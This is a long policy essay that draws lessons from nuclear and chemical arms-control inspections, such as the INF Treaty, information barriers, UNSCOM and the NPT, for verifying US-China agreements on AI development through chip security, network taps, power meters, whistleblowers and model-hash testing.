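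Suppose the factory shipped 100 missiles a year, including five hidden banned ones. Inspectors who opened eight at random each year would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one banned missile in a single year, and about a 72% chance over three years. The X-rays made cheating even riskier.

Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States no longer made anything there that they could mistake for a banned missile, but it accepted the inspectors for the sake of equal treatment. The two sides used their rights differently. The Los Angeles Times (1989) counted 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna.

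Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes other rules that protected secrets. The hosts checked the visitors' equipment on arrival. Only the hosts could take photographs, using the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print. If the hosts covered an object large enough to be a banned missile, they had to show that it wasn't one. Inspectors recorded facts, and only their governments could allege a violation.

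The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when Soviet officials objected to, among other things, how the Americans stored X-ray data on magnetic tape. Three rail cars left the factory unscanned. Experts from both capitals met there and settled the matter in five days without changing the treaty. The worry about the tapes was reasonable, because analysts may later learn more from stored data than they can today.

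### Covering the equipment and answering the question

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site on another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it can use *managed access*, negotiating what the inspectors see. It may remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances and their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a random sample of buildings instead of searching them all.

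In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. Suppose a company covers a machine because its design is a trade secret, and the inspectors suspect that the machine makes nerve agent. The host could let them test the waste pipe for nerve agent and its residues without uncovering the machine. If the host refused that too, the inspectors would report that their question was unresolved.

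The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections is sensible but untested, because no government requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. One reason may be that an accuser looks foolish if its inspectors find nothing. Negotiators could reduce that risk by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that require no accusation, as the INF Treaty did.

### How an information barrier works

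Managed access fails when the object itself is the secret. To confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, inspectors must measure its radiation, and a full measurement could help them work out the warhead's design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects civil nuclear plants, began the Trilateral Initiative to solve this problem. Their answer was an *information barrier*, equipment that shows an inspector only an agreed answer and hides the underlying data. It works roughly as follows:

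1. The governments agree on the questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is there less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material? Is there more than an agreed mass, say 2 kilograms?
2. Both sides watch the device measure samples that are not secret. It should pass one that meets the conditions and fail one that does not.
3. The host places the sealed container among the detectors, behind a screen that blocks the inspectors' view and any signal from the equipment.
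4. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies give the ratio of the two kinds of plutonium. Another counts neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240. If the neutrons indicate 180 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the container also holds about 3 kilograms of plutonium-239.
5. A computer inside the barrier, with no connection to the outside, compares the results with the agreed limits. A green light means that the container meets all the conditions, and a red one means that it fails at least one.
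6. The host cuts the power, which erases the data. The inspectors put a numbered seal on the container so that nobody can swap it later, and both sides test the open samples again.

The questions must stay fixed, because if inspectors could change the mass limit and measure again, each answer would halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow a range of 10 kilograms to about 10 grams. A green light also shows only that an object meets the criteria the governments chose. Any 3-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it came from a warhead.

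The harder problem is trusting the machine. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter or memory chip, while the inspectors worry that it contains a switch that turns the light green for anything. Whichever side builds the device, or is left alone with it overnight, could have tampered with it. Inspectors can't take it home afterwards to check it, because the host won't release equipment that has measured a secret object.

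One solution is to build several identical devices together from simple parts and choose among them at random. Suppose there are ten, and the host secretly alters one. The inspectors pick one to use and five others to take apart. They have a 50% chance of finding the altered device and only a 10% chance of using it. Altering two devices would lower the host's chance of getting one used undetected to about 9%. The host can examine spare devices for transmitters in the same way.

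Britain and Norway began testing these ideas in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so a leak of weapon secrets would have been illegal. Scientists from the two countries jointly designed an information barrier, which remained a prototype. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the country dismantling a weapon and Britain sending the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The project showed that people from a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such work without learning how to make one.

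The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with a nearly complete draft agreement that neither Washington nor Moscow put into use. Its engineers had shown that the approach could work, but both governments' interest had faded.

### Intelligence gathering in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. They then began to pursue the people doing the hiding, including Saddam's Special Security Organisation, which also protected him from assassins.

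While UN inspectors were working in Iraq, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, was vulnerable to this because it borrowed most of its staff and much of its equipment from governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

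The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN and not for their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not give them information in return. In January 2003 Saddam still accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too. They had carried out about 700 inspections when the United States invaded that March, and Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

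The spying does not fully explain Iraq's conduct. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that the regime expected sanctions to continue whether it confessed or kept denying, and that it had trouble controlling its own officials. Iraq had also lied about its biological weapons. But Coe and Vaynman note that most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved sensitive sites such as palaces and security offices, which is consistent with fear for Saddam's safety. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. After 1998 they had no inspectors who could have corrected them, and US intelligence relied almost entirely on presumption when it concluded in 2002 that the weapons programmes continued.

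### American and Russian inspections after New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile by counting the shapes under covers that the host country had placed over the warheads. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

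New START inspections never resumed. According to ScheerPost (2022), Russia refused to admit American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors could not reach sites in the United States. Six months later, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its part in the treaty's checks altogether. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

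By August that time had run out. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that nuclear risks should be reduced (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their agreement does not give anyone the right to enter a missile base.

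Inspections should last as long as the limits they check. The INF Treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, although its ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then neither side had the right to send inspectors to settle the dispute.

### Rules a drafter could borrow

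Equal inspection quotas are the easiest rule to write, but they can give unequal coverage. At the start of the INF Treaty, 20 visits to different sites could have covered nearly two-thirds of the 31 American sites but only 15% of the 133 Soviet ones. For AI data centres, each side could inspect a fixed share of the other's declared sites, say one in five each year. The country with more sites would receive more visits, but a cheater in either country would face the same odds of inspection.

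Joint equipment takes years to build, so the engineers should start before the politicians agree on limits. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods later used to verify the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI moves too fast for two decades of preparation, but American and Chinese engineers could begin building and trying to break monitoring devices now, using computers that hold no secrets.

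The questions should be narrow and written into the agreement. "Did any training run here exceed the agreed amount of computation?" has a yes or no answer, while "What are you training?" gives inspectors an excuse to spy. Narrow questions will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so both governments should be able to propose new questions at fixed intervals, but neither should be able to add one during an inspection.

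No inspector should work for an intelligence service, and the agreement should forbid inspectors from passing on anything beyond the agreed answers. A government that doubts the other side will obey should grant less access. The INF inspectors openly reported to their own governments, which was tolerable because they stayed outside the factory and saw little. UNSCOM's inspectors could go almost anywhere, so Iraq needed to know that they worked only for the UN. If Washington and Beijing can't find inspectors whom both trust, they should use their own and keep them outside the inspected sites.

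## Checking AI development across borders

A rack of AI chips looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or forecasting the weather. Inspectors can count warheads even under covers, but to check an AI rule they have to learn what the chips computed. The code, data and model weights would show this, but they are the secrets companies guard most closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a rival might check compliance despite this secrecy. It considers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

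### Four claims to confirm

Under their scheme, each side would first declare its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

1. The declared work happened as stated. If a company says it trained a model with certain code and data, it did.
2. The test results are genuine, and the declared models and data meet the rule.
3. The known data centres do no large undeclared work.
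4. No large undeclared data centres exist.

Nobody has broken the rule on a large scale if declarations are accurate, test results are genuine, known data centres do no undeclared work and there are no secret data centres. But a cheater needs to defeat only one check and will pick the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations, 90% of faked test results, 80% of undeclared work in known data centres and 30% of secret data centres. A sensible cheater would build a secret data centre, so the system would catch only 30% of cheating, even if inspectors caught 99% of false declarations. A joint test, however well written, only helps check that test results are genuine.

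Nobody knows how well a search for secret data centres would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis suggesting that searchers could find a site as powerful as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That analysis does not establish the smallest site they could find, and researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, while developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

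### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, and a full version of any one could support all four claims.

| Layer | What it can show | How ready it is | Who must trust the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips ran | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure against a determined state | Inspectors, and also the host if the chips are foreign |
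| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Pilots, and the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Both sides |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all the work done | Simple sensors, but unfinished methods of analysis | Both sides |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Nobody |
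| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a company's account | Could start soon | Nobody |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | In use for other treaties | Nobody, but other governments must trust the agency's word |

The security features inside chips give the most exact evidence. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, which could record every job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. But chipmakers tend to put speed before security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own security technology and the comparable technology of its competitor AMD. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

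Relying on these features would also require more trust from China than from the United States. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would have to trust records signed by American-designed chips. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, its owners would worry about what else the chips were reporting. American inspectors would have to trust records signed by Chinese-designed chips, such as Huawei's, only where Chinese data centres used them.

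A *network tap* is a separate device that copies a random sample of the data travelling between machines so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers can add simpler taps to existing data centres, but the closer a tap sits to the chips, the more surrounding equipment they must redesign. Both sides must also trust the processor that handles the copied data, though *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to log a cluster's traffic without such a processor.

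Power meters can help inspectors find out whether any work is missing from a data centre's declarations, though they don't show what a chip computed. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3.1 × 10^25. Inspectors re-run random pieces of the declared jobs on a secure computer to confirm that they are real, then add up all the jobs and compare the total with the meter readings. If the method is accurate to within 10%, about 3 × 10^24 operations could go unnoticed. The method is therefore precise enough to check a limit of 10^26, but not the limit of 10^24 that some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed. The same error matters more each year, because developers need less and less computation to reach a given ability.

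Whistleblowers are useful because training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 employees knew of a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If only 20 knew, it would be 18%. The real chances are probably lower, since a government can threaten everyone at once, and AI may reduce the number of engineers who need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a company can't easily keep a worried employee from reaching an inspector.

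Interviews have the same weakness, because a small, loyal group can agree on a story. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission, but they can't publish much of it. The UN's experience in Iraq also suggests that their work has to stay separate from the inspections. People can still make the devices more trustworthy. For example, tampering with a chip's design would normally involve several approvals and leave a paper trail, so more people could reveal it.

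### Turning goals into checkable claims

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe. It examines how governments can turn broad aims into concrete claims that the other side can check. An inspector can't confirm a broad aim such as "AI must stay under human control". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by Amodo, a company that builds monitoring equipment, gives examples of claims an inspector could confirm, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones.

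Baker and colleagues warn that a claim can be easy to check without addressing the danger. A government could prove that it had kept to a compute threshold while a smaller model gained the ability to attack power stations.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The evidence in the table falls roughly into these categories. Interviews are a form of oversight, signed test records are a form of proof, and taps and power meters are part of a data centre's infrastructure. A rule could use all three, for example by asking inspectors to visit a site, check its signed records and read its meters.

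The paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and work with public authorities and industry. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust. Neither government has to adopt any of this, but because Chinese and American researchers wrote the paper together, officials in Beijing will find it harder to dismiss verification as an American scheme.

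Some of the testing has begun. Amodo is building a pilot that copies the traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the results. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. The published failures will be more informative than the companies' own optimistic claims, because both companies have a commercial interest in the idea.

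Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification approaches needed years of research, but that greater physical access could often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. However, a country that allows more access also reveals more information to its rivals, a problem that stopped earlier arms-control talks.

### The developers' request

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for this technology in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon become automated and accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,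 and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. US Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, as quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

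OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the statement, and he reportedly discussed the tools with the White House (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, then recommended using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Another American think tank, the Center for American Progress, wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement after their September meeting. The lists the two governments published that month included the dialogue but not verification.

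Beijing has reason to be cautious about the request. The signatories work mainly for the leading companies, and they addressed Washington, which might design the tools alone. A pause would also preserve any lead that existed when it began. But the signatories' companies would have to slow down too, and tools that could prove they had would protect China better than a promise.

### One model, from test to release

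Suppose both countries require developers to pass a joint safety test before releasing a powerful model. An American company passes, but Chinese officials suspect that it will release a different model from the one it submitted. The company won't show them the weights. It could still satisfy them as follows:

1. The company freezes the model and calculates its hash, the same kind of code that would seal the tasks in a joint test. The hash covers the weights, the safety filters and the standing instructions that the model receives. The company publishes it.
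2. The test runs on chips with *Confidential Computing*, a feature that keeps data encrypted and releases it only to one approved program. The company loads its encrypted model and the testers load their encrypted questions. Both sides have read the program beforehand, but neither can see the other's data.
3. The program recalculates the hash of the model it received, runs the test and reports only the hash and the score. The chip signs this report with its secret key.
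4. After release, the company's servers sign a record of each answer, including the hash of the model that produced it. The records stay with the company.
5. The testers pick 150 records at random. A secure computer, in a room that both sides guard, loads the model with the published hash and repeats those requests. It reports how many answers match.
6. Power meters and network taps show whether the servers did any large amount of work that left no records.

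If the company had used another model for 2% of its answers, a random sample of 150 answers would include at least one from that model about 95% of the time. Even an honest company's answers may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how much difference to allow.

The weights are safe from the testers mainly because they are so large. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so if each check released 1,000 bits, the testers would need 8 billion checks to extract the whole model. A thousand bits could still reveal a small secret, such as a detail of how the company built the model, so the agreement should specify the exact contents of each report as well as its length.

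The company will also want to update the model, and every update changes the hash. Requiring a full test each time would discourage it from fixing security flaws, but exempting "minor" updates would let it decide what counts as minor. One compromise would let urgent fixes go live at once, with a new hash, and require a full test within two weeks.

For an open-weight model, the testers can do most of this themselves by downloading the published file and comparing its hash with the one from the test. Chinese companies publish more of their leading models, so the elaborate procedure would mostly apply to American ones. This results from the American companies' own choice to keep their weights secret, though they might still call it unfair. The procedure would also apply to a Chinese company that made the same choice.

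The first three steps are the closest to ready. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not be secure against a well-resourced government, and in this example China would have to trust American chips. Cryptographic proofs could reduce that problem. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct. These proofs don't require trusting the chip, although producing one for a large model can take far more computing than running the model. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for records that show tampering and proofs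 that reveal nothing about a model's weights.

### When the checking device looks like a weapon

A government that accepts a rival's device in its data centres has to consider whether the device could also be used to spy on them or shut them down. China raised both concerns in 2025 about chips that its companies were buying for ordinary use.

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, citing the need to protect Chinese users' data (China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025)). It noted that US lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts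 had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature" (Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025)).

Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that criminals and enemy states would exploit any backdoor or remote kill switch. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for its own agencies. Researchers found flaws in the device that others could have exploited.

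The argument is sound, but a seller's assurance can't prove that a chip has no hidden function. The bill that worried Beijing was public, and Nvidia would have had to obey it if it passed. An American official would be just as doubtful if Huawei offered the same assurance while China's legislature debated a tracking law.

Baker and colleagues suggest much the same precautions for devices built for verification as for information barriers, such as using a simple shared design and taking apart a random sample. The host could also watch the devices being made, scan each one, keep them off the internet and limit what they send out. These steps would be much harder for an AI chip, which is far more complicated and contains commercial secrets. A power meter is easier to trust because there is less room in it to hide anything.

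### A device that reports and a device that can switch off

The bill that alarmed Beijing, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law. The Commerce Department could choose from several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location checks. In mid-November the bill was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill.

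The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away. The check can therefore show that the chip is not in China while revealing little about where in the region it is. The check works only if nobody else gets the chip's secret key.

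The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this. Even if Nvidia can add tracking, that does not mean the H20 already had it.

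Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. A host that knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare, which is why the INF Treaty allowed short-notice inspections.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think governments could introduce some checks on a chip's location, user and purpose within about a year, and that these might later help to monitor international agreements. Reusing the checks would save time, but China would first encounter them as a way of enforcing restrictions against it. Applying the same checks to American chips in American data centres would require a separate agreement.

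The Chip Security Act's location checks would only report where chips are, but Nvidia's critics also wanted controls that could switch chips off. One version is *offline licensing*, in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new digital permit. If the host disconnects a reporting device, inspectors will become suspicious but the chips will keep running. If it disconnects a device that needs permits, the chips will stop working. The government that issues the permits could therefore cripple its rival's data centres in a crisis by not renewing them.

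Mistakes also do more harm when chips shut down automatically than when they only report violations. Suppose 100,000 chips check in once a month, and one check in 10,000 wrongly signals a violation. With reporting, officials would have ten false alarms a month to sort out. With automatic shutdown, ten chips would stop each month, perhaps interrupting a job that used thousands of others. A hacker who took control of the permits could cause much more disruption.

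A switch is also useful to a government that does not care about AI safety. If Washington demanded one, Beijing could not tell whether Washington feared dangerous models or wanted a weapon. Location reports also have some military value because they show where the chips are, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The argument for switches is that a report does not stop anyone. Switches would also make a secret data centre useless even if nobody found it, which helps with the hardest of the four claims. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which parties. Their other suggestion, which is easier to accept, is for the host to issue permits to its own chips while inspectors monitor the equipment that issues them. Chips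 in a secret data centre would still need permits, so the inspectors could notice the extra requests but could not refuse them.

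## Accepting the same limits and giving something back

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on American chips abroad but not on the same chips at home. A rival is more likely to accept checks if the government proposing them accepts them too, or offers something in exchange. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the longest-running test of both ideas, because its terms are openly unequal.

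### The nuclear bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other country that joins agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other country make them |
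| II | All other members | Neither make nor acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members, and exporters | Accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear material, and sell nuclear goods to non-nuclear states only where inspectors can follow them |
| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

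The non-nuclear states accepted stricter duties in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons, which may have been worth more than either. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

### Johnson's offer

The treaty nearly failed because Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany, feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets and disrupt their plants while American and British competitors worked undisturbed. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts this history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

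On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept inspections that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA inspect "all nuclear activities in the United States" except those with direct national security significance, once inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The two offers helped persuade West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries to accept the treaty.

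Inspecting every eligible American and British plant would have doubled the IAEA's inspection budget. Australia suggested that the agency fully inspect only plants that were advanced in design or sensitive for international competition, and other governments agreed. The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. Under it, the US government decides which plants to list, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect.

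The IAEA inspected very few of the listed US facilities. White-Horton and Lane estimate in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* that it carried out 700 to 1,000 inspections between 1981 and 2017, at about 20 of roughly 300 listed facilities. More than 600 of those inspections took place at five government sites, where the United States was mostly storing or diluting plutonium and uranium it no longer needed for weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports in *US-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the IAEA inspected only 12 of the more than 250 plants the commission had licensed and listed.

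The two countries did not accept the same limits, because a West German plant was certain to face inspection and most American plants never did. But the IAEA concentrated on the American plants that foreign competitors worried about. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors, though some only had to submit reports. Between 1983 and 1985 its inspectors made unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a new enrichment plant in Ohio.

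West Germany ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, years before the first inspection under the American agreement. As allies, they could rely on President Johnson's promise that the United States would accept inspections too. China and the United States cannot rely on each other's promises, so inspections under an AI rule should begin in both countries on the same day. Both have already accepted the principle of inspection, since China made its own, narrower offer to the IAEA, which took effect in 1989.

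An AI agreement should not copy the American right to take plants off the list of sites open to inspection. The NPT allows the United States to make nuclear weapons, so it breaks no rule by moving uranium to an unlisted site. If Washington and Beijing had both promised to keep training runs below a limit, a right to remove data centres from the list would let either of them exceed that limit at an unlisted site.

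### Inspections that protect commerce

Under Article III.3, inspections must not hamper members' economic or technological development. The standard agreement between the IAEA and non-nuclear states turns this into specific rules, and American negotiators copied many of them. The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs. It must protect commercial secrets and may not pass what it learns to other governments. It can study the most sensitive designs on the owner's premises without taking copies. Where possible, it uses instruments at a few strategic points in a plant.

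The standard agreement also limits the purpose of inspections. They cover all peaceful nuclear material in a country, but "for the exclusive purpose" of checking that none of it goes into weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2017). An AI agreement could use the same phrase to limit inspectors to the agreed questions.

Inspectors with narrow access can miss violations. In the 1980s Iraq did secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

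### Where the bargain lost credibility

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have theirs, and New START has expired. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with the five. Defenders of the NPT reply that a cut of more than 80% is a real achievement, and that Article VI requires members to negotiate but sets no deadline. The second argument is weaker, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion. An AI leader that promises to share the benefits "in time" would also be making a promise without a deadline, so a drafter should attach dates to it.

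The complaint about technology began with India, which never joined the NPT. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. Many developing countries saw the group as a cartel that wrote its own rules and withheld technology they had been promised in Article IV. The suppliers answered that the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and that Article IV protects only countries that keep their promise not to build weapons. The danger was real, but the suppliers also protected their own position in the market.

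One response was to guarantee countries a supply of reactor fuel without giving them the technology to make it. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan, from which a country can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Countries can use the reserve without giving up their right to enrich uranium.

The exemption for India did more damage to the suppliers' case. From 1992 the group's members generally sold only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group waived this condition for India, which had tested more weapons in 1998 and kept its arsenal. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that India, Israel and Pakistan still accept inspections only at the facilities they declare.

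Supporters of the waiver argued that it put more reactors under inspection and that India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology. Critics answered that a country outside the treaty now had much the same access to nuclear trade as countries that had given up nuclear weapons, and that if India imported uranium for its civil reactors, it could use more of its own for weapons. Pakistan wanted criteria that any country outside the treaty could meet. That would have been better, because exempting a named friend makes a safety condition look like a favour. An AI rule that exempts American allies should specify what they did to earn the exemption and let China qualify in the same way.

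### The aims of the chip controls

China would most like to buy its advanced AI chips from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the US export controls on these chips, and officials have given several reasons for them. When BIS introduced the main controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and improve military planning. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. In December 2024, BIS added restrictions on chipmaking equipment "to impair the capability" of certain countries to make their own advanced chips.

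According to the trade briefing *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a US export rule of January 2025 was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted safety and security measures access to large numbers of chips and the best American models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule's country-by-country controls. But it kept an older licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, wherever their data centres are, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May.

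The controls have also loosened at times. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in force since January 2026, replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include testing in the United States, checks on customers and remote users, and proof that American buyers have enough chips. The checks on users could reduce military risk, but the supply condition protects American buyers without making chips in China safer. Trump had also announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales, which is hard to explain as a security measure.

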